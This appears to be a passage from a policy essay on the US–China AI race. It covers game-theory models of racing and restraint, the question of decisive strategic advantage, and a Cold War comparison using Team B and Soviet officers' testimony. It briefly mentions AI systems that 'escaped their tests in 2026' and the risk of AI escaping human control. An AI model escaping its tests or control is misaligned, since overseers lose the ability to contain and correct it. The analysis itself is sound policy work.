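Transformer based its article on a forthcoming study by the article's author, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. For example, the defence software company Palantir and the AI company Scale AI pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI one worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 on the need to beat China to AGI, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

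The article discloses its connections. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the author is a resident journalist. The same foundation has funded two of the research organisations that, according to the article, shaped President Biden's chip restrictions. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race a fiction, so he was not neutral. The quotations and contracts are still real, but they show who benefited from the story, and the article accepts that some of the people who told it were sincere.

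Critics in both China and the United States suspect that Anthropic's policy proposals serve its commercial interests. People's Daily reprinted a *Global Times* article titled *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), and a Tsinghua researcher told *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A general slowdown might benefit Anthropic if it left the company in first place.

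The companies reply that a claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Anthropic adds that it has given up money for its beliefs. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of near-term profit. The ban surely cost Anthropic some sales, but it may also have made distillation harder and pleased American officials, who are customers as well as regulators. According to Fudan University, Anthropic won a Defense Department contract two months before the ban and became the first company with a frontier model cleared for classified networks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic later placed engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive hacking, presumably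 against China and Iran.

The companies' interests also conflict. Nvidia earns more if China can buy its chips, and Anthropic faces weaker competition if China cannot. Each tells Washington that its preferred policy is how America wins. Officials can check the companies' claims about chips against production figures and their claims about Chinese models against government evaluations, but the companies have given them almost nothing they can check about what Chinese leaders fear.

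## How the judgment of China enters arguments for racing or slowing down

Thompson often hears the following argument when he talks to people about AI safety:

1. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. America cannot slow down unless China does.
3. China will not slow down.
4. Therefore America cannot slow down.

How seriously China takes catastrophic AI risk matters most to step 3, which is a prediction about what Beijing will do. Step 1 is a claim about the technology, so its truth doesn't depend on what Xi Jinping believes. Step 2 depends mainly on how much a Chinese lead would harm the United States, though a careful government with a lead would be less dangerous than a reckless one.

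Step 3, the claim that China will not slow down, could be true for several reasons. China's leaders might not fear losing control of AI, or might fear it less than slow growth. They might also fear it as much as anyone does but expect the United States to race anyway. The claim also doesn't specify which terms China would refuse. When Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, the proposal came with tighter chip controls. The argument works only if China would refuse every arrangement, including one that bound both countries and let each check on the other. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, accept that neither country is ready to slow down but think the two governments still have plenty to talk about.

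### The argument as a game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows made-up payoffs for the United States, where a higher number is better.

| Case | Both restrain | US races alone | Both race | US restrains alone | Restraint pays if the chance that China restrains is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Above 2/3 |
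| Greater danger | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 1/3 |
| Large prize for racing alone | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Never high enough |
| Ruinous race | 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 | Anything at all |

If racing is moderately dangerous and *p* is the chance that China shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4*p* on average, because it yields 4 if China also shows restraint and 0 if China races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3. If racing is more dangerous, its average value falls to 1 + *p* and the threshold falls to 1/3.

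An official who sees a 40 per cent chance of Chinese restraint should race if the danger is moderate, since racing is then worth 2.4 and holding back 1.6. If the danger is greater, racing is worth only 1.4 and the same official should hold back. Two people can therefore agree about China and still disagree about policy because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

If racing alone brings a large prize, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. When both sides face the same choice, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Better evidence of China's sincerity would not change this, because an American government certain that China would hold back would still get a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. Only an enforceable deal that penalizes whoever races would change the outcome. If a race would be ruinous, the United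 States should hold back even if it is sure that China will not. The American choice depends on beliefs about China only when neither the reward nor the danger of racing is large enough to settle it.

Researchers disagree about which game theory model fits the two countries' race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the US research organisation RAND, uses the prisoner's dilemma. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The two cases in the table with thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 are trust dilemmas. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by another RAND author, Root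 (2026), finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and the leading country is more likely to win. The result depends heavily on how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If both think it would be terrible, both pause. If both worry more about the rival getting ahead, both race, and this is most likely when they are almost level. Between these extremes, either both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up. People who see China as a rival worry about the last outcome because China is behind.

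In the model, governments also have more reason to pause if winning brings a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, but they cite open letters and public opinion polls, which do not show what the Politburo thinks. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

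The chance that China holds back also differs from the chance that it takes the risk seriously. If China faced the same moderate-danger payoffs, its leaders would hold back only if they thought the United States was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. After President Trump's statements in September 2026, they could hardly have thought so. Even a Chinese government that was very afraid of losing control would then have raced, and Americans would have taken this as proof that it did not care.

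### Whether the winner could dominate everyone else

How much a country would gain by winning the AI race depends largely on whether AI can give it a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talks as if it can. In September 2026 he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

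Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage. He said people who work on nuclear security have great trouble believing that it would let China destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. These opinions are compatible because ordinary commercial and military gains might make racing alone worth 4.5, which is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma without a decisive advantage.

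Believers in decisive advantage expect AI systems to take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* explains that even a small lead would then keep growing. The leader could use its AI to develop new weapons, missile defences and hacking tools until it could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when AI improves faster. If AI capability doubles every three months, a country with a six-month lead has AI four times as capable as its rival's. If faster research makes it double every month, the same lead makes the country's AI 64 times as capable.

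Sceptics doubt that anyone could get or keep such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with only today's systems, yet fail to defeat one that is a single step behind. They add that spies could steal the leading model, because AI companies cannot yet keep out the best-resourced state hackers, and that a losing country could sabotage its rival's data centres. They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which factories still have to build. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, likewise says there is no single threshold at which a country that arrives a week late has lost. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, and China would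 probably keep its position if its AI were always nearly as good.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. A country that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy or block almost every warhead, because even a few could kill millions of people. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to improve methods of attack enough to overcome them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people trying to predict how a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas trying to predict how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it isn't evidence that the deterrent would fail.

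The history of nuclear weapons also gives the sceptics some support. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that coming second, third or fourth in developing them made much difference during the Cold War. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not turn them into lasting dominance. But AI could still be different because, unlike bombs, it could help design better versions of itself.

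A belief in decisive advantage also makes racing more dangerous, whether or not the belief is true. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, a race would greatly raise the risk of a war between great powers. A Chinese government that expected to lose everything would have reason to attack or sabotage American AI first. Anyone who assigns a higher value to racing alone because of decisive advantage should therefore also assign a lower value to a race between both countries.

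### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that AGI may come soon and that whoever controls it could dominate. They still think racing is a mistake, because solving the alignment problem would remove only one of several dangers. Somebody could misuse an obedient AGI to seize power, a rival could start a preventive war, or rapid change could overwhelm societies. People could also hand so much work and authority to AI systems that they gradually lost control, even if the systems remained obedient. Laws, treaties and public debate help with these problems, but a race leaves too little time for them.

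Racing also weakens the technical research that is supposed to make it safe. Many safety researchers test whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if nobody will stop when it is. Researchers also have less time to work. If a race makes development twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the extra danger, and the value of racing alone to 3 because decisive advantage is doubtful. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races.

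With those numbers, though, a government that was even slightly unsure of its rival would still race, because racing never scores less than restraint and scores 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. If racing while the rival held back scored 2.5, restraint would become the better choice once the chance of the rival holding back passed two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, and they do not say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country can make its rival less likely to race.

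### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people think the danger of losing control is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it when alignment became urgent, using the time to make its most advanced systems safe without China catching up. Extra time may be more useful at that stage than now, because researchers could study the systems that worry them instead of guessing about them.

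Whether this works depends on how China responds, as some invented dates show.

| Case | US reaches dangerous AI | China reaches it | Time the US can spend on safety before China arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months |
| Only the US speeds up | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |
| Both speed up | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |

If only the United States speeds up, it gains six months with the most dangerous systems. If China speeds up too, the United States gains nothing and the world has six fewer months to prepare. Slowing China down would lengthen the American lead without speeding up American development, which is why some people who want more time for safety also want chip controls.

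The American lead over China looks thin. In April 2026 Bessent put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for advantages that disappear in months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Those percentages cannot be converted into months of lead, and the best models will score similarly on a test that has become easy for them, however much their abilities differ.

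A country also has to choose to use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that the Trump administration would, because the administration has shown little concern for alignment. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, found that competition pushes companies to spend less time on safety. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he notes that companies once held models back for many months but now often allow only days or weeks for outside testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their written policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some training for safety reasons, so companies do sometimes use part of a lead in this way. But those delays lasted weeks or a couple of months, and people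 who think alignment will take years would consider even a six-month lead far too short.

### Talk of a race as a cause of one

The claim that talk of a race is self-fulfilling holds that China's choice depends on America's. In the case of moderate danger, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that China would restrain itself if it saw the United States doing so, but only a 20 per cent chance if it saw the United States racing. Restraint is then worth 2.8 to the United States and racing 2.2. An American analyst who watched China during a race and assumed that the 20 per cent chance was fixed would value restraint at only 0.8 and advise the government to keep racing, even though American racing was part of the reason the chance was so low.

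If a country could gain a lot by racing while the other held back, American restraint would change little without an enforceable deal, because China would have the same temptation to race as the United States.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no AGI race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were open-weight. Some of these signs have since weakened. Chinese authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed limits on AI exports. The idea of a race may have contributed to these restrictions, but a government protecting valuable technology would have done much the same. DeepSeek's founder also appears to want AGI for its own sake. The best direct evidence that the idea of a race has influenced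 China is still the single complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about Washington's talk of global dominance.

Some Chinese reactions to American alarm seem confident rather than fearful. A day after Bessent's remarks about "no day after tomorrow", the Chinese news site Phoenix published *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (2026), a commentary that treated them as proof of American anxiety. It contrasted local opposition to American data centres with China's calmer building programme, and said that Chinese open models had matched mainstream American ones at a fraction of the cost despite the technology blockade. Readers would have concluded that China was doing well and should carry on. One website's commentary is weak evidence about the leadership, but it suggests that talk of a race can encourage a rival to compete out of pride as well as fear.

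### Jervis's spiral and deterrence models

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two ways a conflict can get worse. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and watches its opponents for weakness. If they make concessions, it concludes that they will give way again, so its opponents should stay firm. The standard example is the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s.

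In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but whatever one does to protect itself makes the other less secure. Leaders know that their own intentions are defensive and assume that the other side knows it too, so they interpret its reaction as hostility. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, describes the result as escalation driven by uncertainty and worst-case thinking. The usual example is Europe before 1914. Firmness makes a spiral worse, but reassurance can encourage an aggressor, so leaders who mistake one situation for the other may bring about what they hoped to prevent.

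The dispute over chips can be read as a spiral in which each side takes the other's efforts to protect itself as evidence of ambition. The United States limited chip sales to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, and many people in China saw an attempt to contain their country. Xi called for faster progress in core technologies, which would make sense for any country that had lost access to them. Anthropic's head of national security then cited Xi's words to the Senate as evidence that the Party wanted dominance.

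People who prefer the deterrence model can point out that Chinese hackers have attacked American targets, Chinese companies have obtained smuggled chips, and China sought technological leadership before the sweeping chip controls existed. They would also note that when the United States let Nvidia sell better chips to China, China showed no visible restraint in return. But those sales had commercial motives, and Beijing had little reason to see them as an offer of restraint to reciprocate.

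Each government also suspects the other of using AI safety to gain an advantage. American critics say that China wants to write the world's rules for AI. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI rules and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official who already distrusted American safety proposals could quote him as proof, just as Americans quote Chinese officials who complain at safety talks about chip controls.

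Such suspicions are harder to test with AI than they were with missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI the way people count planes. A foreign observer may be unable to tell whether a data centre is being used to train factory software or plan cyberattacks, and a cautious general will assume the worse. In November Bessent described the new dialogue with China as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews. Two months earlier he had warned that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. A government can believe both, but the fear of falling behind favours racing, while the wish to prevent misunderstanding favours reassurance.

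Jervis's models also leave out part of the problem, because they deal with what states fear from each other, whereas an AI system that escaped control would threaten both sides. Even two governments that trusted each other completely might let their companies race for profit. Governments might also hold back despite complete distrust if they thought the race would ruin them both.

The United States could test which model fits better by visibly holding back for a limited time. If the spiral model is right, China would probably respond with some restraint of its own, whereas if the deterrence model is right, it would use the time to catch up. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 were not a fair test, because the companies chose them, not the White House. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek and MiniMax became more cautious about releasing their models, but MiniMax at least was reacting to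 a scare with its own model.

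## The Cold War dispute over whether Soviet leaders thought nuclear war winnable

In the 1970s and 1980s, American analysts argued over whether Soviet leaders feared nuclear war as much as Americans did. Some thought Soviet leaders expected to win such a war, while others thought they knew it would ruin both countries. After the Cold War ended, an American researcher asked the officers who had written the Soviet war plans about this. The dispute therefore has something close to an answer, unlike the current one over how seriously China takes catastrophic AI risk.

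Writers still draw on the Cold War for opposite purposes. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses parallels with the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for a US–China détente based on AI arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the hawkish analysts of 1976 and argues that Americans still make the mistakes those analysts pointed out.

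### Team B

By the mid-1970s Soviet nuclear forces had been growing for a decade, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about the reason. A presidential advisory board thought the official estimates might understate the Soviet threat, so it asked for a second opinion. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, gave outside experts access to the secret evidence and had them write a rival assessment. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, three panels took part. The one that studied Soviet aims became known as Team B.

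Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, and General Daniel Graham among those who attended in August. The organisers had deliberately picked people known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

Team B's main complaint was about mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival thinks as you do. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that the Soviets did too. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed such a war "could be fought and won" and wanted as much superiority as they could get. The official estimate of December 1976 was similar, reporting that under Soviet doctrine, nuclear war was winnable, although the State Department's analysts refused to describe Soviet aims in those terms.

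In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that outside review was legitimate and some of the criticisms were valid, but that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. According to Powerbase's *Team B*, Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and scholar of Soviet strategy, thought it unsurprising that a panel with ominous assumptions had reached ominous findings.

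### How Pipes inferred belief

Pipes made the case publicly in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", which the magazine *Commentary* published in July 1977. His main evidence was Soviet military writing, in which officers discussed nuclear weapons as a way to win a war, whereas American strategists, many of them civilians, discussed them mostly as a way to prevent one. The Harvard Crimson's *An Impossible Dream* traces the Soviet view to committees of politicians, officers and scientists that met from the mid-1950s. By 1959 the committees had concluded that nuclear weapons were the decisive instruments of modern war. Moscow made its missile forces a separate service that winter.

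Pipes thought Soviet spending confirmed what the officers wrote. A country that only wants to deter an attack needs enough surviving weapons to destroy the attacker's cities. Friel (2012), summarising Pipes, writes that a country planning to fight and survive would also want strong defences at home and weapons that could destroy the enemy's forces. The Soviet Union was building large missiles that threatened American silos and investing in shelters and civil defence. Pipes added that a country that had lost perhaps 60 million people since 1914 to wars, famine and purges would judge unacceptable damage by its own standard.

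Friel notes that such a doctrine meant Soviet leaders would try to survive a general war and recover quickly if one broke out, but not necessarily that they were planning an attack.

To infer the leaders' beliefs from this evidence, Pipes had to assume that the officers expressed the views of the whole leadership and that the leaders bought missiles and shelters for the reasons the officers gave. Garthoff attacked the first assumption, but almost nobody at the time questioned the second.

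### Garthoff's reply and the Tula speech

Garthoff believed the Soviet leadership accepted mutual deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return, and considered this the best way to avoid war. He agreed that Soviet forces would try to win if deterrence failed, but he thought preparing for that was any general staff's job and revealed little about what the Politburo expected.

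His claim that Soviet leaders accepted their country's vulnerability relied mainly on published material and on conversations with Soviet diplomats during arms control negotiations. This evidence had its own weakness, because a government that wanted to reassure Americans would have used the same channels.

The two sides also disagreed about a speech that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, gave in Tula in January 1977, two days before Jimmy Carter became president. Brezhnev called it absurd to claim that his country was seeking superiority in order to strike first. People who agreed with Garthoff took this as a statement of policy from the one man who could make it. Sceptics saw an appeal to the incoming president that committed Moscow to nothing. A book note from the Hoover Institution argues that from the late 1960s Moscow worked hard to persuade Americans that it shared their ideas about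 nuclear strategy, while Soviet officers set out their own thinking in mostly classified journals. Any leader might have said what Brezhnev later did, that nuclear war was "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*.

Fritz Ermarth took a middle position in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*. He thought the Soviets hoped to survive and prevail if war came, and that they believed preparing to do so would help prevent it. On this view, a Soviet shelter could be evidence both of an effort to deter war and of a plan to win it.

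### What Soviet officers said afterwards

John Hines, who had analysed Soviet forces for the US government in the 1980s, began interviewing former Soviet officers, weapons designers and Party officials around 1990. He asked people from different organisations the same questions and interviewed some of them again over several years. With Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull, he reported the results in "Soviet Intentions 1965–1985", a 1995 study for the Pentagon. Burr and Savranskaya first published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

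The best-known story comes from General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the Soviet General Staff. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) reports that he attended a 1972 exercise at which officers told Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, destroy 85 per cent of industry and leave the armed forces with a thousandth of their strength. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Defence Minister Andrei Grechko several times whether this was really only an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise before he left the General Staff in 1990.

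Other testimony supports the story. In 1968 the country's leading missile research institute told a Defence Ministry council that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Danilevich also recalled that in the early 1980s Fidel Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line, including possible nuclear strikes on the United States. Soviet experts explained what the fallout would do to Cuba. This exchange is better evidence than the Tula speech because the Soviets were arguing against nuclear war in private, to an ally.

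But Danilevich also told Hines that "we thought that we could win a nuclear war" by striking the Americans and then using Soviet superiority. He said that until the early 1980s, planners accepted that the country might survive. Burr and Savranskaya therefore go too far when they write that nobody in the leadership believed survival was possible. Some of the planners' optimism was artificial, because Danilevich's superiors never circulated the 1972 findings for fear of hurting morale, and later studies made the results look less terrible by assuming that more warheads would fail or miss.

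| Question | Pipes and Team B | Garthoff | Later testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Moscow want superiority? | Yes | The leaders had disavowed it | Yes, though mainly for security |
| Did it accept mutual vulnerability? | No | Yes | As a fact, but never as desirable |
| Did leaders expect to win a nuclear war? | Yes | No | Political leaders had little hope, but some planners thought it possible |
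| Did military plans show what political leaders believed? | Largely | No | Often not |

On whether Soviet leaders thought nuclear war winnable, Garthoff was closer to the truth about Brezhnev, and Pipes was partly right about the planners. Team B was right that the Soviets wanted superiority and did not see deterrence and preparing to fight as alternatives. The testimony also shows that Brezhnev misled his audience at Tula when he denied seeking superiority, but probably told the truth when he denied wanting it for a first strike. The Soviets did keep the option of attacking pre-emptively if they thought an American strike was about to begin.

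None of this is certain, because Hines could not get into the military archives for the period, and the account of Brezhnev's trembling hand rests on one man's memory twenty years later. Hines had also spent the 1980s arguing against analysts who thought the Soviets were eager to use nuclear weapons. Former officers had reason to present themselves as peaceful, but they also admitted things that made them look less peaceful, such as the drive for superiority and plans to reach the English Channel.

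The interviews also challenged the idea that the leaders bought missiles to carry out a strategy. In 1969 Soviet leaders met to choose between two new missiles and ended up producing both. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had run missile and nuclear tests, repeatedly proposed reducing the number of missile types. Dmitri Ustinov, who had long overseen the arms industry, refused because he worried about unemployment. Hines concluded that the factories' need for steady work drove the size of the arsenal more than military planning did. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded.

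### Able Archer

Almost all the former Soviet officials Hines interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Some American decisions added to that fear. Pipes told WGBH that a panel under President Carter had reached much the same conclusions as Team B, and that Carter then issued the directive PD-59. The directive put more weight on targeting what Soviet leaders valued, including their own hold on power. The Americans meant to strengthen deterrence, but Soviet officials saw a plan to kill them in a surprise attack.

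In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer 83, to rehearse the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, later said Moscow had feared that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. American officials disagreed about how frightened the Soviets had been. In 1984 intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. In 1990 the advisory board that had asked for Team B concluded that the fear had probably been real.

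The Soviet officers' accounts did not settle whether Moscow feared an attack. Danilevich remembered "a period of great tension", especially in 1983, but denied there had ever been a war scare in the General Staff. He thought the KGB exaggerated military dangers because it did not understand them. Another Soviet general, quoted by The Black Vault, said the two sides had badly misread each other but that war was never imminent between 1970 and 1987. Neither man could speak for the KGB or for Yuri Andropov, who was then leading the country from a hospital bed. The KGB may well have been alarmed while the General Staff stayed fairly calm, so the question may have no single answer.

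### Doctrine, weapons and fear

The texts Pipes read overstated how ready the Soviets were to use nuclear weapons. Hines found two Soviet tactics textbooks from 1966, both edited by the same general. The one sold to the public dealt mostly with nuclear war, while the secret one dealt entirely with conventional fighting under the threat of nuclear attack. Moscow wanted its enemies to expect a massive nuclear response, so it had reason to hide its more cautious plans.

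American analysts made the dispute worse by citing Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as if they were still policy in the 1980s. Some translators rendered *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting". Western readers of China's 2017 AI plan have had similar trouble with old texts and ambiguous words. Chinese military journals require the same caution from readers, since an officer's plans for AI in battle may be poor evidence of what Xi Jinping fears.

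Each side also misread the other's missile silos. Soviet tests had shown that a ground explosion up to a kilometre away could push a silo three metres out of the earth. When satellite photographs showed American silos close together and poorly covered, the General Staff concluded that the Americans could not be planning to ride out an attack and must intend to strike first. Many American analysts saw the Soviets strengthening their silos and concluded that they were preparing to fight a nuclear war, when their main purpose was to keep enough missiles to retaliate. Observers of Chinese data centres could make the same kind of error, because the purpose of a data centre is just as hard to judge from outside.

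The 1972 exercise is most useful for the AI debate because Brezhnev did very little afterwards. He had supported investment in missiles that could survive an attack, but he did not stop the build-up, and Danilevich said the leadership never again looked seriously into nuclear strategy. Brezhnev evidently believed in the danger but did not restrain his own arms industry. A Chinese leader could likewise sincerely fear losing control of AI and still let companies and ministries press ahead, so rapid Chinese progress would not prove that he was unafraid.

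Hines thought American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet build-up much, because the pressure to build came from inside the country. This suggests that a fearful rival may not reciprocate restraint. But he also found that Soviet designers mostly followed American advances in technology, so American decisions influenced which weapons the Soviets built more than how many.

The dispute among Americans was partly about US policy. Hines noticed that analysts who wanted the United States to prepare to fight a nuclear war tended to find that the Soviets were already doing so, while those who favoured pure deterrence tended to find that the Soviets agreed with them. A senior American strategist admitted to Hines that frustration with US policy had influenced how he described the Soviets. People who want to slow AI and people who want to race face the same temptation to describe China in ways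 that support the policy they prefer.

### Where the parallel fails

The Cold War dispute was about how Soviet leaders responded to a danger they accepted, whereas much of the argument about China is about whether its leaders accept the danger at all. Nobody in Moscow doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. The Soviets had seen Hiroshima and tested hundreds of bombs of their own, and their officers could give Brezhnev an estimate of the dead. Catastrophic loss of control over AI is still a forecast. The AI systems that escaped their tests in 2026 showed that smaller failures can happen, but no adviser could give Xi a figure like 80 million based on comparable evidence. A well-informed Chinese leader might honestly doubt the danger, as many American officials do.

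China's incentives also differ from those of the Soviet Union. Deterrence required Soviet leaders to seem willing to use nuclear weapons, so their military texts probably made them look less afraid than they were. China gains little by seeming unafraid of runaway AI and can win goodwill abroad by expressing concern. An observer who takes Chinese statements literally is therefore more likely to overestimate China's fear than to underestimate it.

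Fear also protected better against nuclear war than it would against a loss of control over AI. Short of an accident or unauthorised launch, somebody had to order a nuclear attack, and a leader whose hand shook at a rehearsal was less likely to give the order. An AI system could escape even if every leader feared it, because engineers might cause the disaster by training or testing a more capable model. The Soviet Union could keep thousands of missiles for decades without using one in war, but AI developers run their systems every day, and China expects those systems to produce economic growth, which missiles did not.

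## US policies that make sense whether or not China is serious

American officials will have to make policy on AI and China while the evidence about Xi Jinping's fears is still ambiguous, much as they made nuclear policy for decades before anyone could ask Soviet planners what they had believed. They can look for policies that would turn out reasonably well whichever reading of China is right.

### Choosing without knowing

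The table assigns made-up values to three broad policies in two cases, one where China is serious and one where it is not. "Serious" again means that China would give up something substantial to reduce catastrophic AI risk. A policy's regret is the difference between its value and the value of the best policy in the same case.

| Policy | Value if China is serious | Value if it is not | Regret if serious | Regret if not | Largest regret |
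|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race without talks | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Narrow verified cooperation | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause alone | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Pausing alone is the best policy if China is serious, assuming China would then hold back too, and racing is best if it is not. Narrow cooperation is never the best policy, but it never scores more than 1 point below the best, so an official who mainly wants to avoid a large mistake should choose it.

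An official who weighs the odds instead would usually reach the same answer. With a 40 per cent chance that China is serious, cooperation is worth 5.8 on average, racing 4.8 and a pause 3.8. Cooperation has the highest average as long as the chance is between 20 and 80 per cent, so people who disagree widely about how likely China is to be serious could still support it.

The result depends on how much Chinese developers would learn from the talks. If they learned so much that cooperating with an unserious China was worth less than 1, cooperation's largest regret would exceed 5, making it the riskiest of the three policies. Someone choosing by expected value would abandon cooperation sooner. If they saw a 40 per cent chance that China is serious, they would prefer racing once the value of cooperating with an unserious China fell below about 3.3.

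The values also depend on the assumption that narrow cooperation would slow the United States very little. Anyone who thinks a short delay could give China a decisive strategic advantage would give racing a value much higher than 6.

The next table compares six real proposals in the same two cases.

| Proposal | Gain if China is serious | Gain if it is not | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Faster response to an accident in either country | A way to explain an American accident before Beijing retaliates | Nobody answers, or China asks a price for answering |
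| Shared definitions of dangerous incidents | Both sides know what to report | A written standard to hold China to | Each side interprets the words its own way |
| Exchange of safety methods | Safer Chinese models | Some insight into Chinese work | Chinese models also become more capable |
| Verification research | Limits that each side can check | Better monitoring of Chinese computing power | Tampering and false confidence |
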